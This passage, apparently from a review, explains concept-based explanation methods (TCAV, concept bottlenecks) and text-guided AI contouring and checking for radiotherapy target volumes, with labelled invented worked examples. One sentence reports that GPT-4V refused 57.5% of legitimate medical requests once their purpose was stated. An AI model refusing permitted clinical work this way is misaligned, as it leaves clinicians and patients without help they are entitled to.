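The next step resembles gradient saliency, except that it measures the effect of a small step along v instead of a small change in one voxel. If a is the list of activations for one image and F is the output to explain, the sensitivity is

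S = limit, as ε → 0, of [F(a + εv) − F(a)] / ε = ∇F(a) · v

Suppose the layer has only two values, with v = (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient of F = (0.5, −0.2). Then S = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.28, so a small step towards the concept raises the output.

S describes one image. To describe a group, Kim and colleagues calculate the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), the share of images in which S is positive:

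TCAV = (number of images with S > 0) / (number of images)

Even two random sets of pictures will produce a vector, which can have a high score. If the gradient of F points in nearly the same direction for every image, almost any vector will score close to 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. Meaningless vectors should average about 0.5, while a real concept should score consistently higher or lower. This test removed a false result that dots were important for recognising zebras.

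To check the method against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The share of wrong captions differed between the networks. The researchers then removed the captions and measured the loss of accuracy to find how much each network depended on them. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched the result. Fifty people who saw only saliency maps of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

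They also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, which is consistent with its tendency to grade mild disease as moderate. A doctor who saw this wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight. The researchers already knew about the overgrading, so the example shows that concept vectors can help explain a known error, but not that they can find a new one.

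### A worked illustration in level IV

The following numbers are invented. A hospital wants to know whether a network that draws neck CTVs from CT and PET responds to PET-positive nodes in right level IV. The hospital defines F as the sum of the network's raw outputs, z, over that level. It collects 60 past patients with such a node and 60 without, matched for tumour site and node size.

The hospital computes the vector from 40 patients in each group and tests it on the other 20 in each. The linear classifier labels 36 of these 40 test patients correctly, so the activations contain information about the node. The hospital then calculates S in 50 further patients and finds it positive in 43, a TCAV score of 0.86. A positive S means that the concept favours including level IV. If level IV lies outside the current contour, the concept favours expanding the contour, but the edge moves only where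 z rises above zero.

The hospital also tests "extension beyond the capsule" on a second network, which draws postoperative targets from the planning CT alone. The labels come from pathology reports.

| Invented results | PET-positive node | Extension beyond the capsule |
|---|---|---|
| Test patients classified correctly | 36 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| TCAV score over repeated runs | 0.80 to 0.91 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
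| Conclusion | Favours including level IV | No usable vector |

The classifier does no better than chance for extension beyond the capsule, so the hospital should ignore the TCAV score for that concept, even if one run gives 0.88.

An explanation for the tonsil patient also requires knowing whether the concept is present, because S shows only what would happen if the activations moved towards it. The software can estimate presence by checking which side of the classifier's boundary the patient's activations lie on. Kim and colleagues do something similar when they sort pictures by how closely their activations align with v.

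If S is positive but the activations lie on the "no node" side, the software could report that the network tends to include level IV for a PET-positive node but did not detect one here. A reviewer who found the 7 mm node on PET would then know what had gone wrong. But a simple program that measured tracer uptake in each level could warn of the same omission more directly. The concept vector is more useful before adoption, when a hospital is checking whether the software responds to such nodes at all.

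Dermatology provides a precedent for combining concepts with other explanations. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) describes ExAID, which explains melanoma classifications through concepts and maps where each concept appears in the image. ExAID explains a diagnosis, so it does not have to explain where an edge lies.

### Examples, labels and access

In one test, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept, which they found with a search engine. A hospital has to find its examples among its own patients, using the same types of scan that the network normally receives. If one patient in 15 has a PET-positive node in right level IV, finding 30 examples requires about 450 patients. Somebody also has to label each example by neck level, which a radiology or pathology report may not specify. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational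 Pathology* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, since curating the labels takes effort but clinicians can check the resulting explanations directly.

The comparison patients matter as much as the examples. If most patients with PET-positive nodes were imaged on one scanner and the comparison patients on another, the vector might represent the scanner. Repeating the procedure with new random patients would not reveal the mistake, because the scanner difference would still produce a consistent score.

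A contouring network also has far more activations than a hospital has patients. A layer with 320 feature maps of 8 × 8 × 8 positions gives 163,840 numbers per patient. With 80 patients, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups perfectly, even groups assigned at random. The classifier's accuracy is therefore evidence only when it is measured in patients who were not used to train it.

Choosing a layer is harder in a U-Net than in a classifier. Skip connections carry information around the middle layer, so a vector there can miss part of a concept's effect on the contour. Testing several layers would help, but a hospital may not have access to any of them. Barragan-Montero and colleagues note that some companies do not let users see inside their models. Hospitals that buy such products would need the vendor to run the test, or would have to use methods that change the scan and observe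 the effect on the contour.

### Concepts that come in degrees

Node diameter and distance to a surgical margin are measurements, so sorting patients into "present" and "absent" discards information. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2019) replaces the classifier with linear regression, which fits the vector v so that v · a is as close as possible to the measurement c. v then points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest, and the formula for S stays the same.

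They also proposed a score that takes account of how well the regression fits and how much S varies between images:

Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

R² is the share of the variation in c that the regression explains. Br is 0.3 when R² is 0.6, the mean of S is 0.2 and the standard deviation of S is 0.4. A poor fit or widely scattered sensitivities bring Br closer to zero, but the TCAV score does not account for either. To compare concepts, the researchers divide every Br by the largest absolute value, so the strongest concept has a score of 1 or −1.

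Their network classified small images of breast lymph nodes as tumour or normal with 92% accuracy. The concepts were measurements of cell nuclei, taken from 300 images of breast tissue. Higher contrast within the nuclei pushed the result towards tumour, with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. A texture measure called correlation pushed it towards normal, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1.

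The most useful result for quality assurance came from the Euler coefficient, a concept that reflects holes in a shape. Its regressions were so unstable that its vectors were effectively random. Over 30 repetitions, the concept was still significant at the 0.01 level in the TCAV test, but not in the Br test (p = 1.0). The analyst therefore needs to check that the vector represents the concept, as well as compare its scores with random ones.

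In radiotherapy, a hospital could use node diameter to test whether larger nodes move the contour outward. It would have to measure R² in patients left out of the fit, because a regression with more activations than patients can reproduce any measurement exactly. It should also plot S against diameter, because a guideline may change the target at a particular size, and averaging S over all patients could hide whether the network does the same.

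### Networks that predict the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model computes its result from named concepts. One part of the network, g, predicts the concepts from the image x, and another part, f, produces the final result from them, so ŷ = f(g(x)). If a predicted concept is wrong, a clinician can correct it and run f again.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used 36,369 knee X-rays to test a model that predicts ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and grades arthritis from them. It graded about as accurately as ordinary networks. Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021) report in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* that correcting the predicted signs improved the results. *TRACE* (2026), which applies a concept bottleneck to brain tumours, cites a similar benefit from clinicians' corrections in breast ultrasound.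 But *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that on images unlike the training data, corrections often require specialist knowledge and do not consistently improve results.

A contour is harder to produce from a list of concepts than a grade is. "PET-positive node in level IV" does not specify where the edge should run on each slice, so f also needs the image. But if f receives the image directly, it can produce a contour without using the concepts, and the list may have little to do with the result. For a nodal CTV, developers could avoid this by having one model draw every neck level as a separate structure and using the concepts only to choose which levels to include. Changing "PET-positive node in level IV" from no to yes would then add the whole level. This would not work as well for the edge around the primary tumour, which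 has no predefined structures to choose from.

Even a strict bottleneck can carry hidden information. Concept predictions are usually numbers such as 0.81 or 0.84, and f can learn to use small differences that are unrelated to the named concept. Salahuddin and colleagues describe research that found such information in the predicted concepts, and cite evidence that the predictions do not always depend on the part of the image where the concept should be.

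Training has to balance accurate concepts against an accurate final result, so developers give the concept errors a weight. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used a weight of 1 for knee X-rays and 0.01 for photographs of birds, acknowledges that its results depend heavily on this choice. Rounding each concept to yes or no would reduce the hidden information it can carry, but would also remove legitimate doubt about a borderline node.

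A concept bottleneck model could also check contours instead of drawing them. In *Explainable fetal ultrasound quality assessment with progressive concept bottleneck models* (2022), a network first outlines the relevant structures, and users can inspect these outlines before the model assesses the quality of the scan. A CTV checker could predict which levels a contour contains and show that list to the reviewer before assessing the contour. The ultrasound study does not show how well this approach would work for a target without visible edges.

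### Concepts in networks that outline structures

The closest experiment to the 2022 proposal used the heart rather than a target volume. In *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (2021), Janik, Dodd and colleagues trained a U-Net to outline the two ventricles and the heart muscle. The 100 patients fell into five equal groups, four with different heart diseases and one healthy. They wanted to know whether the network had learned features typical of each disease.

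The team drew its concepts from the images instead of defining them beforehand. Software cut the heart images into small patches, passed them through the network, and grouped them into 65 clusters by their middle-layer activations. Each cluster was a candidate concept. The team selected 18 clusters based on how many patches came from each patient group, but only eight of these produced usable TCAV scores. Another 25 clusters that the team had not selected also gave significant scores, so the selection rule was a poor guide to which concepts mattered.

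For a given concept, the scores hardly differed between diseases. The gap between the highest and lowest averaged 3.4 percentage points and was largest, at about 25 points, for a cluster that partly represented the right ventricle. Janik and colleagues suggest that the network had learned anatomy rather than disease, because the training penalised only errors in the outlines. The network was also fairly weak, with an average Dice score of 0.66 in the 30 patients kept out of training.

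The same could happen with a CTV network. But a heart's outline doesn't depend on the name of the disease, whereas the stage of a throat cancer changes which levels the training contours include. A CTV network would therefore benefit more from learning signs of stage, if they are visible on its scans. The heart study doesn't show whether it would learn them.

Another cardiac study, *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification* (2019), used finished outlines to detect coronary artery disease. Its concepts were standard measurements, such as a low peak rate at which the heart ejects blood. The network could also turn activations back into outlines, so the researchers added the concept vector to the activations and looked at how the heartbeat changed. They report visible changes in how the left ventricle contracted, but Salahuddin and colleagues considered the generated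 images too poor to show these changes. A developer could try the same check on a CTV network by adding v at one layer, running the remaining layers and measuring how far the contour moves.

Research on brain tumours has mostly looked for concepts in individual filters. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) examined three networks that outline visible tumours on MRI. According to the summary in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), some filters responded to grey matter, white matter or swelling, and separate filters responded to the whole tumour and its core. Related work traced how information passed from edge detectors to tumour detectors. These findings show that parts of a contouring network can have recognisable functions, but the networks had been trained to outline the whole tumour and core, among other regions, so finding a clinical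 reason that was never a training label is a harder test.

In a liver study, researchers tested which measurable properties of a tumour affect a network's response. They changed CT images step by step to increase that response and recorded how the outlined tumour's features changed. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) reports that the network was sensitive to the tumour's brightness and roundness, in line with medical knowledge. A network trained on artificial tumours also responded to less relevant features. The method is useful for comparing training sets, but the study did not use concept vectors and the tumours were visible.

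The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* notes that researchers have not explored concept-based explanations much in medical imaging. It suggests that the need to supply examples may be one reason.

### Overlapping and missing concepts

Many clinical concepts occur together. PET-positive nodes are often large, so the vectors for these two concepts may point in similar directions. Suppose the vector for a large node is (1, 0) and the vector for a PET-positive node is (0.8, 0.6). If the network responds only to size, the gradient is (1, 0), but S for the PET concept is 0.8. A text explanation would name PET uptake as a reason although the network does not use it.

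Kim and colleagues address this with relative vectors, which compare related concepts with each other instead of with random images. A hospital could compare PET-positive and PET-negative nodes of the same size. If the resulting vector is (0, 1), S falls to zero and the test no longer gives the false reason. This works only if somebody thinks of the possible confusion and the hospital has enough patients to test for it. Large nodes without uptake and small nodes with uptake may both be rare.

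The method also assumes that a flat boundary separates patients with the concept from those without it. This assumption may fail if, for example, extension beyond the capsule looks different in small and large nodes. Concept activation regions, which *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes, allow the boundary to take other shapes. But a more flexible boundary fits chance differences more easily, which is already a problem with so few patients.

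There is no way to show that a list of concepts is complete. The network might include level IV mainly because of the patient's body size or arm position, which a list of clinical concepts would miss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar point about concepts that people label in advance, and mentions language models as a source of further candidates. Automatic clustering, as in the heart study, can also propose concepts that nobody expected, but *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* warns that these are not guaranteed to be meaningful or coherent. Somebody still has to look at the patches and decide what they represent.

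### Unstable vectors and significant trifles

Changing the comparison patients changes the vector and therefore the explanation. Repeated runs show how much the explanation varies, but with many runs, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 over 500 runs, an average of 0.52 differs from 0.5 with a p-value below 0.001. Yet S would be positive in only about 52% of patients, which is of no practical use.

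The size of the effect is therefore more informative than its p-value. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, ask for concept tests with effect sizes and confidence intervals, using signs such as spiky tumour edges or dead tissue. They also ask for evidence that explanations stay stable across scanners and training runs, and for reader studies that show better decisions without automation bias. No concept-based explanation of a CTV has met any of these requirements.

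### From a group to one patient

A TCAV score of 0.86 in past patients does not mean that a PET-positive node explains the next patient's contour, because in 14% of those patients the concept had no effect or changed the output in the opposite direction. The score also counts a tiny positive S the same as a large one. Using a different method, Jiang (2026) found in *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* that what a single model relies on can differ considerably between images.

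Kim and colleagues present the group result as an advantage because it saves people from judging a whole class of images one saliency map at a time. That is reasonable for commissioning, where the hospital wants to know how the software generally behaves. But a reviewer has to approve one contour, so the software should calculate S for that patient with each of the repeated vectors. If the sign of S changes from one vector to another, the software should not name the concept as a reason.

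Even if a concept's effect has a stable sign, it may be too small to matter in practice. A developer could add a realistic amount of the concept to the model's activations and redraw the contour to see whether the edge moves by 8 mm or not at all. That amount could come from the average difference in activations between past patients with and without the concept. Adding a large amount could produce activations that no real scan would, as blanking out part of a scan does, so the result would still need checking against real patients.

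Once the vectors exist, calculating S takes less time than the slower saliency methods. It needs one backward pass for each region, and that pass can be reused for every concept at the same layer. Reading the explanations takes longer than calculating them, and Barragan-Montero and colleagues doubt that explanations are the best check when staff adapt treatment with the patient on the couch.

### Reasons that leave no trace in the images

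*From Vision to Context* points out that a network trained only on images has no access to clinical facts the images do not record, so no concept vector can recover a finding such as a broken node capsule.

If a classifier trained on enough examples does no better than chance in any layer, this suggests that the network cannot take the concept into account, and reviewers should check for the concept by hand in every patient. A result better than chance is harder to interpret. Surgeons may remove more tissue when the cancer has spread beyond the capsule, and the larger scar shows on CT. The classifier might then label 28 of 40 patients correctly, and the software would report "extension beyond the capsule" when the network had responded to the extent of the surgery. This explanation would sound convincing but be false for a patient with a large scar and an intact capsule. Comparing patients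 who had the same operation would reveal the mistake.

A clinician can enter the missing fact into a concept bottleneck. If the software draws each neck level separately and uses the concepts to choose the dose, entering "extension beyond the capsule, level IV" would move that level into the 64 Gy volume. The contour would then agree with the pathology report, provided somebody had read it and entered the right level.

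## Checking the contour against the patient record and the guideline

Several research groups have built contouring networks that use both the scan and facts from the patient's record, such as the stage of the cancer, supplied as text. Programs that compare a finished CTV with the record and the guideline are mostly still proposals, although the parts needed to build a simple one exist.

### Contouring from a scan and a clinical text

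*LLM-driven Multimodal Target Volume Contouring in Radiation Oncology* (Park et al., 2023) introduced LLMSeg, which draws breast and prostate CTVs from a CT and a short clinical text. For breast cancer, the text gives the side, the type of surgery, the T stage (the size and extent of the tumour) and the N stage (spread to lymph nodes). A language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, turns this text into lists of numbers. The model's weights stay fixed, but training adjusts a few extra vectors in front of the text so that the numbers become useful for contouring.

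LLMSeg combines these numbers with the image features at every level of a U-Net's encoder. It uses cross-attention, which weights image features by how closely they match the text, and text features by how closely they match the image. Skip connections carry the result to the decoder, so "left" or "N1" can affect both which regions the network includes and where it draws their edges.

Later models differ mainly in the text they receive. RO-LMM, described in *End-to-End Breast Cancer Radiotherapy Planning via LMMs with Consistency Embedding* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023), receives a treatment strategy that a language model writes from the clinical reports. The figures for RO-LMM and the three models below it come from the review *From Vision to Context*.

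| Model and target | Text | Dice with text | Dice without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSeg, breast CTV, home hospital | Side, stage, surgery | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| LLMSeg, breast CTV, two other hospitals | Side, stage, surgery | 0.82 and 0.84 | 0.73 and 0.44 |
| RO-LMM, breast CTV, home hospital | Treatment strategy | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RO-LMM, breast CTV, outside patients | Treatment strategy | 0.76 | 0.69 |
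| TG-SegNet, rectal CTV | Patient details, stage, required regions | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Guideline-prompted network, cervical CTV for internal radiotherapy | Instructions from guidelines | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| RadFormer, visible head and neck tumour | Facts from the patient's record | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The gap between 0.84 and 0.44 is less impressive than it looks, because that hospital used a different make of scanner and another image-only network scored 0.64 on the same patients. Much of the gain came from knowing which breast to treat, since the network without text often contoured both. In an expert rating at that hospital, LLMSeg earned 99% of the marks for choosing the correct side and 78% for including the right regions, against 27% and 33% for the image-only network. Its contours were therefore often still wrong in some respect, even with the stage and surgery in the text.

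The language model mattered mostly outside the home hospital. When Oh and colleagues replaced it with a four-digit code that recorded the same facts, the Dice score fell only from 0.829 to 0.821 at the home hospital, but to about 0.74 and 0.73 at the other two.

Guideline text made no clear difference to the cervical CTV. According to *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy*, the data came from only 32 patients, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. General guidelines also don't supply the details about the individual patient that are missing from the scan. TG-SegNet receives a list of the regions to include, so somebody has already chosen those regions, and that choice is what a reviewer most needs to check.

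Text may help less with visible tumours. RadFormer scored 0.76, only slightly better than the 0.74 of an nnU-Net without text. *Exploring Prompt Alignment with Clinical Factors in Zero-Shot Segmentation VLMs* (Pai, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) applied LLMSeg's method to visible lung tumours and reported a score of 0.43, compared with 0.69 for nnU-Net.

### Changing, removing and rewording the text

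None of these scores proves that a network used the text correctly. Buchner and colleagues point out that a model can match the reference perfectly while ignoring the text, if the scan alone is enough. They propose three tests:

- Change one clinical fact, keep the scan the same, and check that the contour changes in the right direction and by the right amount.
- Remove the text for a whole set of test patients and measure how much worse the contours become.
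- Reword the text without changing its meaning, and check that the contour stays the same.

Oh and colleagues ran early versions of the first two tests on LLMSeg. For a patient with T1N0M0 cancer of the left breast, raising the T or N stage made the network add the regional nodes, and changing "left" to "right" moved the contour to the other breast. For another patient, lowering N1 to N0 removed the nodes from the contour. These changes are correct, but they are shown only in images of two patients.

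The removal test included all patients. Removing the side lowered the Dice score at the home hospital from 0.829 to 0.424, roughly what would happen if the network chose the wrong breast half the time. Removing the N stage lowered it only to 0.799. Because it affects only some patients and a small part of the volume, this small drop doesn't mean the N stage is unimportant.

To illustrate how a hospital could score the tests, suppose a woman has T1N0M0 cancer of the left breast and has had breast-conserving surgery. Under the rules at LLMSeg's home hospital, her CTV is the whole breast. If she had N1 disease, it would normally include the regional nodes as well. Her breast measures 600 cm³ and the nodal regions 120 cm³. The hospital runs a network on her CT four times, and the results are invented.

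| Text | Correct contour | Network's contour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, T1N0M0 (true) | Left breast | Left breast | Starting point |
| Left, T1N1M0 | Left breast and 120 cm³ of nodal regions | Left breast and 30 cm³ of nodal regions | Fail |
| Right, T1N0M0 | Right breast | Right breast | Pass |
| "Small tumour, left breast, nodes clear" | Left breast | Dice of 0.99 with the starting contour | Pass |

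When the N stage is altered, the network adds only a quarter of the tissue it should. Its Dice score over the whole contour would still be 0.93, so the hospital needs to measure the change inside the nodal regions. It should also test real N1 patients with their recorded stage changed to N0, because this woman's CT may contain signs of her true stage that conflict with the altered text.

A network passes the altered-side test by following the text, so it will also follow a typing error to the wrong breast. A careful doctor who read "right" would stop and ask, because the patient's left breast shows the effects of surgery. Checking the text is therefore more important when a network passes the test.

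For the same reason, it is hard to say what a good result is when researchers give a network wrong text. *From Vision to Context* found few studies that tested networks with wrong or missing text, and their results ranged from a severe drop in performance to almost none. A network that performs just as well with the wrong N stage may have recognised the stage from the scan or may never have used the N stage it was given.

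The correct response to a changed prompt also depends on the structure being outlined. Pai and colleagues altered prompts for VoxTell, a general model that outlines whatever the text describes, in seven patients with visible lung tumours. Changing the tumour's stated location changed the Dice score by more than 0.5 in 63% of trials. Changing the tumour type did so in 2 of 96 trials, and changing the stage usually had little effect. Stage should have little effect on the contour of a visible tumour, whose edges don't move when its stage changes, but the same lack of response would be a serious fault in a nodal CTV.

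VoxTell's scores also depended on how much information the prompt contained. Given only the diagnosis, it scored 0.93 for an adenocarcinoma, a common type, and zero for a leiomyosarcoma, a rare one. With the full clinical description, it averaged 0.86, and adding made-up details barely changed the result (0.855).

### A check that starts from the guideline

A guideline check works on the finished contour, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a network drew it. The program would:

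1. take the tumour site, side, stage and relevant examination findings from the record
2. retrieve the rule for such a patient from the guideline that the hospital uses
3. list the regions that the rule requires and those it excludes
4. outline each region on the scan and measure how much of it lies inside the CTV
5. flag required regions that are missing and excluded regions that are present.

For the tonsil patient, the relevant facts are a tumour on the right, N2 disease and no tumour in the back wall of the throat. The percentages below are invented.

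| Region | Danish guideline | Share inside the CTV | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels II and III, both sides | Required | 97% | Pass |
| Level IV, right | Required | 2% | Flag: missing |
| Level IV, left | Not required | 0% | Pass |
| Nodes behind the throat | Excluded | 85% | Flag: extra |

The missing level IV is now hard to overlook. The program would also flag the nodes behind the throat. The oncologist could still keep them in the contour, but would have to give a reason for departing from the guideline.

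If the endoscopy report is missing, the program cannot determine whether the back wall is clear, so it should send the case to a person. Treating the missing information as a pass would repeat the mistake that let empty masks through the Mayo Clinic's screens.

The region outlines can be wrong too, especially where a large node has distorted the neck. The check also works better for nodal levels than for the edge around the primary tumour, where the program would first have to construct the expected CTV from the GTV.

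Most of the components of a comparison program already exist separately. Commercial tools draw the neck levels. The program must also standardize structure names, because hospitals give the same structure many different names. In *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which GPT-4, given extracts from a naming standard, correctly renamed 96% to 98.5% of structures in 600 patients' files.

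Ding and colleagues also describe a check of finished treatment plans against protocols. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents or past cases and adds the relevant material to a language model's input. Ordinary code compares the doses with the protocol's limits, and the language model only writes up the result. In end-to-end tests, the summaries matched the calculations every time. This is good evidence that the model didn't invent numbers, but not that the software had selected the right protocol. A contour check could work the same way, with code measuring the regions and a language model helping to find facts and passages.

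Buchner and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, in which a language model takes the record and planning CT, retrieves the guideline and writes instructions for a second model, which draws the CTV. The oncologist then approves the contour or corrects it in words. Nobody has built this for CTVs, according to their review, and no model has been shown to draw individual lymph node levels from a guideline's written description. When they tried VoxTell on brain metastases, it outlined the visible tumours well but could not add a margin. Checking a contour is easier because existing tools can draw the regions without interpreting the guideline.

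### MedGemma as a contour reviewer

A model that accepts both images and text might also judge a contour directly. *Supervision-Aware Evaluation of MedGemma for Reference-Assisted Radiotherapy Contour Ranking* (Moon, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on contours of healthy organs in the head and neck, using Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5.

The researchers took expert contours of eight organs from 42 patients and shifted, shrank, enlarged or stretched them by mild, moderate or severe amounts. Each test image showed the altered contour, the expert's original and the differences between them. The researchers asked MedGemma whether the altered contour had a severe geometric discrepancy, then ranked the contours by how much more probable "yes" was than "no" as the model's answer.

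The ranking was measured by average precision, which is high when the severe errors come first. A third of the contours had severe errors, so a random order would score about 0.33.

| What the ranking used | Average precision in 12 test patients |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | 0.317 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no", combined by a trained formula | 0.320 |
| Simple measurements from the images, such as area and overlap | 0.570 |
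| MedGemma's internal state | 0.625 |

MedGemma's yes-or-no answer was no better than chance. Just before answering, the model computes an internal state, which is a list of 2,560 numbers. The researchers trained a linear formula to recognise severe errors from this list, much as an analyst finds a concept vector. The formula worked because the list contained information about the errors that hardly affected the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

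Training alone does not explain the difference. In 30 other patients, the researchers used a more flexible formula for the two probabilities, with as many adjustable values as the formula for the internal state. It scored 0.36, while the internal-state formula scored 0.63.

The language part of MedGemma may not have helped. The numbers that its image encoder passes to the language model gave a better ranking than the final state, both in those 30 patients (0.72) and in 120 patients from another collection (0.66 against 0.59). An expanded set of simple measurements did slightly better still, at 0.79 and 0.67.

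This result is some way from a usable CTV check. The images included the expert's contour, so a program could measure the error directly. The errors were artificial, and Moon and colleagues also report that their tests on kinds of error left out of training failed the control checks. They present the work as a lesson in how to evaluate such models. For a hospital, a model's rating of a contour as acceptable needs testing like any other score, even if the model has useful information inside it.

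### Removing false tumours with GPT-4V

Luo, Hooshangnejad and colleagues (2025), in *A Language Vision Model Approach for Automated Tumor Contouring in Radiation Oncology*, gave a narrower task to a general model, OpenAI's GPT-4V (2023). A detection network first marked possible lung tumours on CT, deliberately including many doubtful ones. GPT-4V then received an image of each candidate, with the lobes of the lung outlined, and a clinical description of the tumour's location. The software discarded candidates that didn't match the description.

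The test set was 30 scans with 221 candidate tumours, 47 of them real. The method cut false detections from 174 to 48 and lost one real tumour. A conventional network that used no text left 94 false detections and lost six real tumours.

GPT-4V's performance depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers split the single image into several, it kept only 30% of the real tumours. When they stopped disguising the medical purpose of the question, it refused 57.5% of requests. Newer models may not have these weaknesses, but a hospital would still have to repeat its tests whenever the model or prompt changed.

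Knowing the lobe is not enough to tell a real tumour from a false one in the same lobe. Removing candidates also does not improve the contours of the real tumours, which were poor, with a Dice score of 0.42. The same approach could delete a stray patch from a CTV, but it could not restore a missing nodal level.

### When the record, the rule or the explanation is wrong

A language model can invent a finding or leave one out. In a guideline check, an invented node adds a region to the required list, and a missed node removes one without warning. One safeguard is to store each fact with the date and supporting sentence from the record, and have ordinary code confirm that the sentence exists. A person still has to read the sentence, because a model can quote "no spread beyond the capsule" correctly and still enter that there was spread.

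The patient record may be wrong. Ding and colleagues describe RadOnc-GPT, a program that used GPT-4o to search the records of 895 patients for cancer recurrence and for bone damage after radiotherapy. Most of the discrepancies between its findings and the hospital's registry were errors in the registry. If a clerk enters N0 instead of N1, a text-guided network will omit the nodes, and a guideline check that uses the same entry will miss the omission. The check should therefore take the stage from the original pathology or imaging report where possible, and flag any conflict with the staging form.

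Guidelines also change. A network such as LLMSeg learns them indirectly from its training contours, so Buchner and colleagues expect that it would need retraining after an update. Retrieval avoids retraining, but can return a passage that is outdated or meant for different patients. For example, the hospital where LLMSeg was developed follows an American guideline for the nodes above the collarbone in N2 disease or worse, and a European one in N1 disease or less. A search for "regional nodes in breast cancer" could return either. Each stored rule therefore needs a version, a date and a statement of which patients it covers, and a clinician has to approve it before the program uses it.

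A well-written explanation that played no part in producing the contour may be the most persuasive kind of failure. In a system with several steps, a language model can retrieve the right rule and explain it correctly while the instruction has no effect on the contouring model. Two errors can also cancel out, so that the contour is correct but the explanation is false. Buchner and colleagues recommend recording and testing each step separately, and warn that a convincing rationale could increase automation bias.

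The altered-fact test can expose an explanation that cites a fact that did not affect the contour. If the software's explanation cites N1 disease as the reason for including the regional nodes, changing N1 to N0 should remove them. If the nodes stay, N1 disease did not cause their inclusion, and the reviewer should disregard the explanation even if this patient does need the nodes treated.

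## Combining the checks in a clinic

No hospital could run every check on every contour, because the slowest take an hour or more. The order below is one workable arrangement with no official standing. It puts the quick checks first and keeps the slow ones for disputed regions.

### Seven steps

| Step | Who acts | What triggers escalation | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the software on local patients | Physicists and oncologists | A structure or patient group falls outside the agreed tolerance | Staff keep making the same correction after launch |
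| 2. Confirm the scans and the record | Planner, then oncologist | A scan is missing, out of date or misaligned, or two reports disagree | The contour fits the scan but contradicts a report |
| 3. Screen the contour | Software, maintained by a physicist | Any flag, or any measurement the program can't make | Errors turn up in contours that passed |
| 4. Look at the uncertainty map | Oncologist | High uncertainty where an error would change the dose | Large corrections in areas marked as certain |
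| 5. Explain disputed regions | Physicist, at the oncologist's request | The record doesn't contain the stated reason, or changing that fact leaves the contour the same | Reviewers accept a wrong contour because the explanation sounds right |
| 6. Decide | Oncologist or authorised delegate | The record and guideline don't settle the question | A colleague or physicist finds an error after approval |
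| 7. Record the edits | Physicist | Edits or test scores cross a preset limit | Edits fall although the software hasn't improved |

The local test comes first because a product that works well elsewhere may not work well in a particular clinic. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence*, found significant differences between products and between patients, mainly for healthy organs. Before testing, the team can compare its own patients with the vendor's description of the training data. Developers can write that description using *AID-RT*, a standard template that came out of a 2023 ESTRO workshop.

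For a CTV, the local cases should include several patients whose target differs from the standard one. The team should also add deliberate errors to some contours, run every automatic check on them and note which errors all the checks miss. The Royal College of Radiologists advises reconsidering the PTV margin at this stage, because automatic contours may have different uncertainties from manual ones.

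In the second step, the planner confirms that the software received the intended scans and that the patient falls within its scope of use. A model trained on CT, for example, shouldn't contour an MRI scan. Before opening the automatic contour, the oncologist uses the stage, examination findings and pathology to list the regions to treat. Making the list first reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

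Contouring software can still draw a structure in the wrong part of the body, according to the 2026 review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, so even a crude screen is worthwhile. For the tonsil patient, comparing the contour with the oncologist's list reveals both the missing level IV and the extra nodes behind the throat.

The uncertainty map might show nothing unusual in level IV, so a reassuring result from one check should never cancel a flag from another. The July review suggests that a physician should always examine low-confidence contours, high-risk anatomy and cases where the PTV overlaps heavily with an organ at risk.

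The oncologist can add the missing level IV without knowing why the network left it out, because the guideline requires it. An explanation is more useful for the nodes behind the throat. A physicist can check whether the network includes them in nearly every local patient or responded to something on this patient's scans. If it includes them in nearly everyone, their presence in the contour is weak evidence about this patient. If it responded to a particular spot, the oncologist should look at that spot again.

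The oncologist then removes the nodes or records a reason for keeping them. If an edge is badly misplaced, deleting and redrawing that stretch may be safer than adjusting it, because Guberina and colleagues found that physicians left most of the original error in place when they edited. Nobody seems to have tested whether redrawing works better. The College also wants clinics to keep a fully manual pathway available in case the software fails.

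### What happens to 1,000 contours

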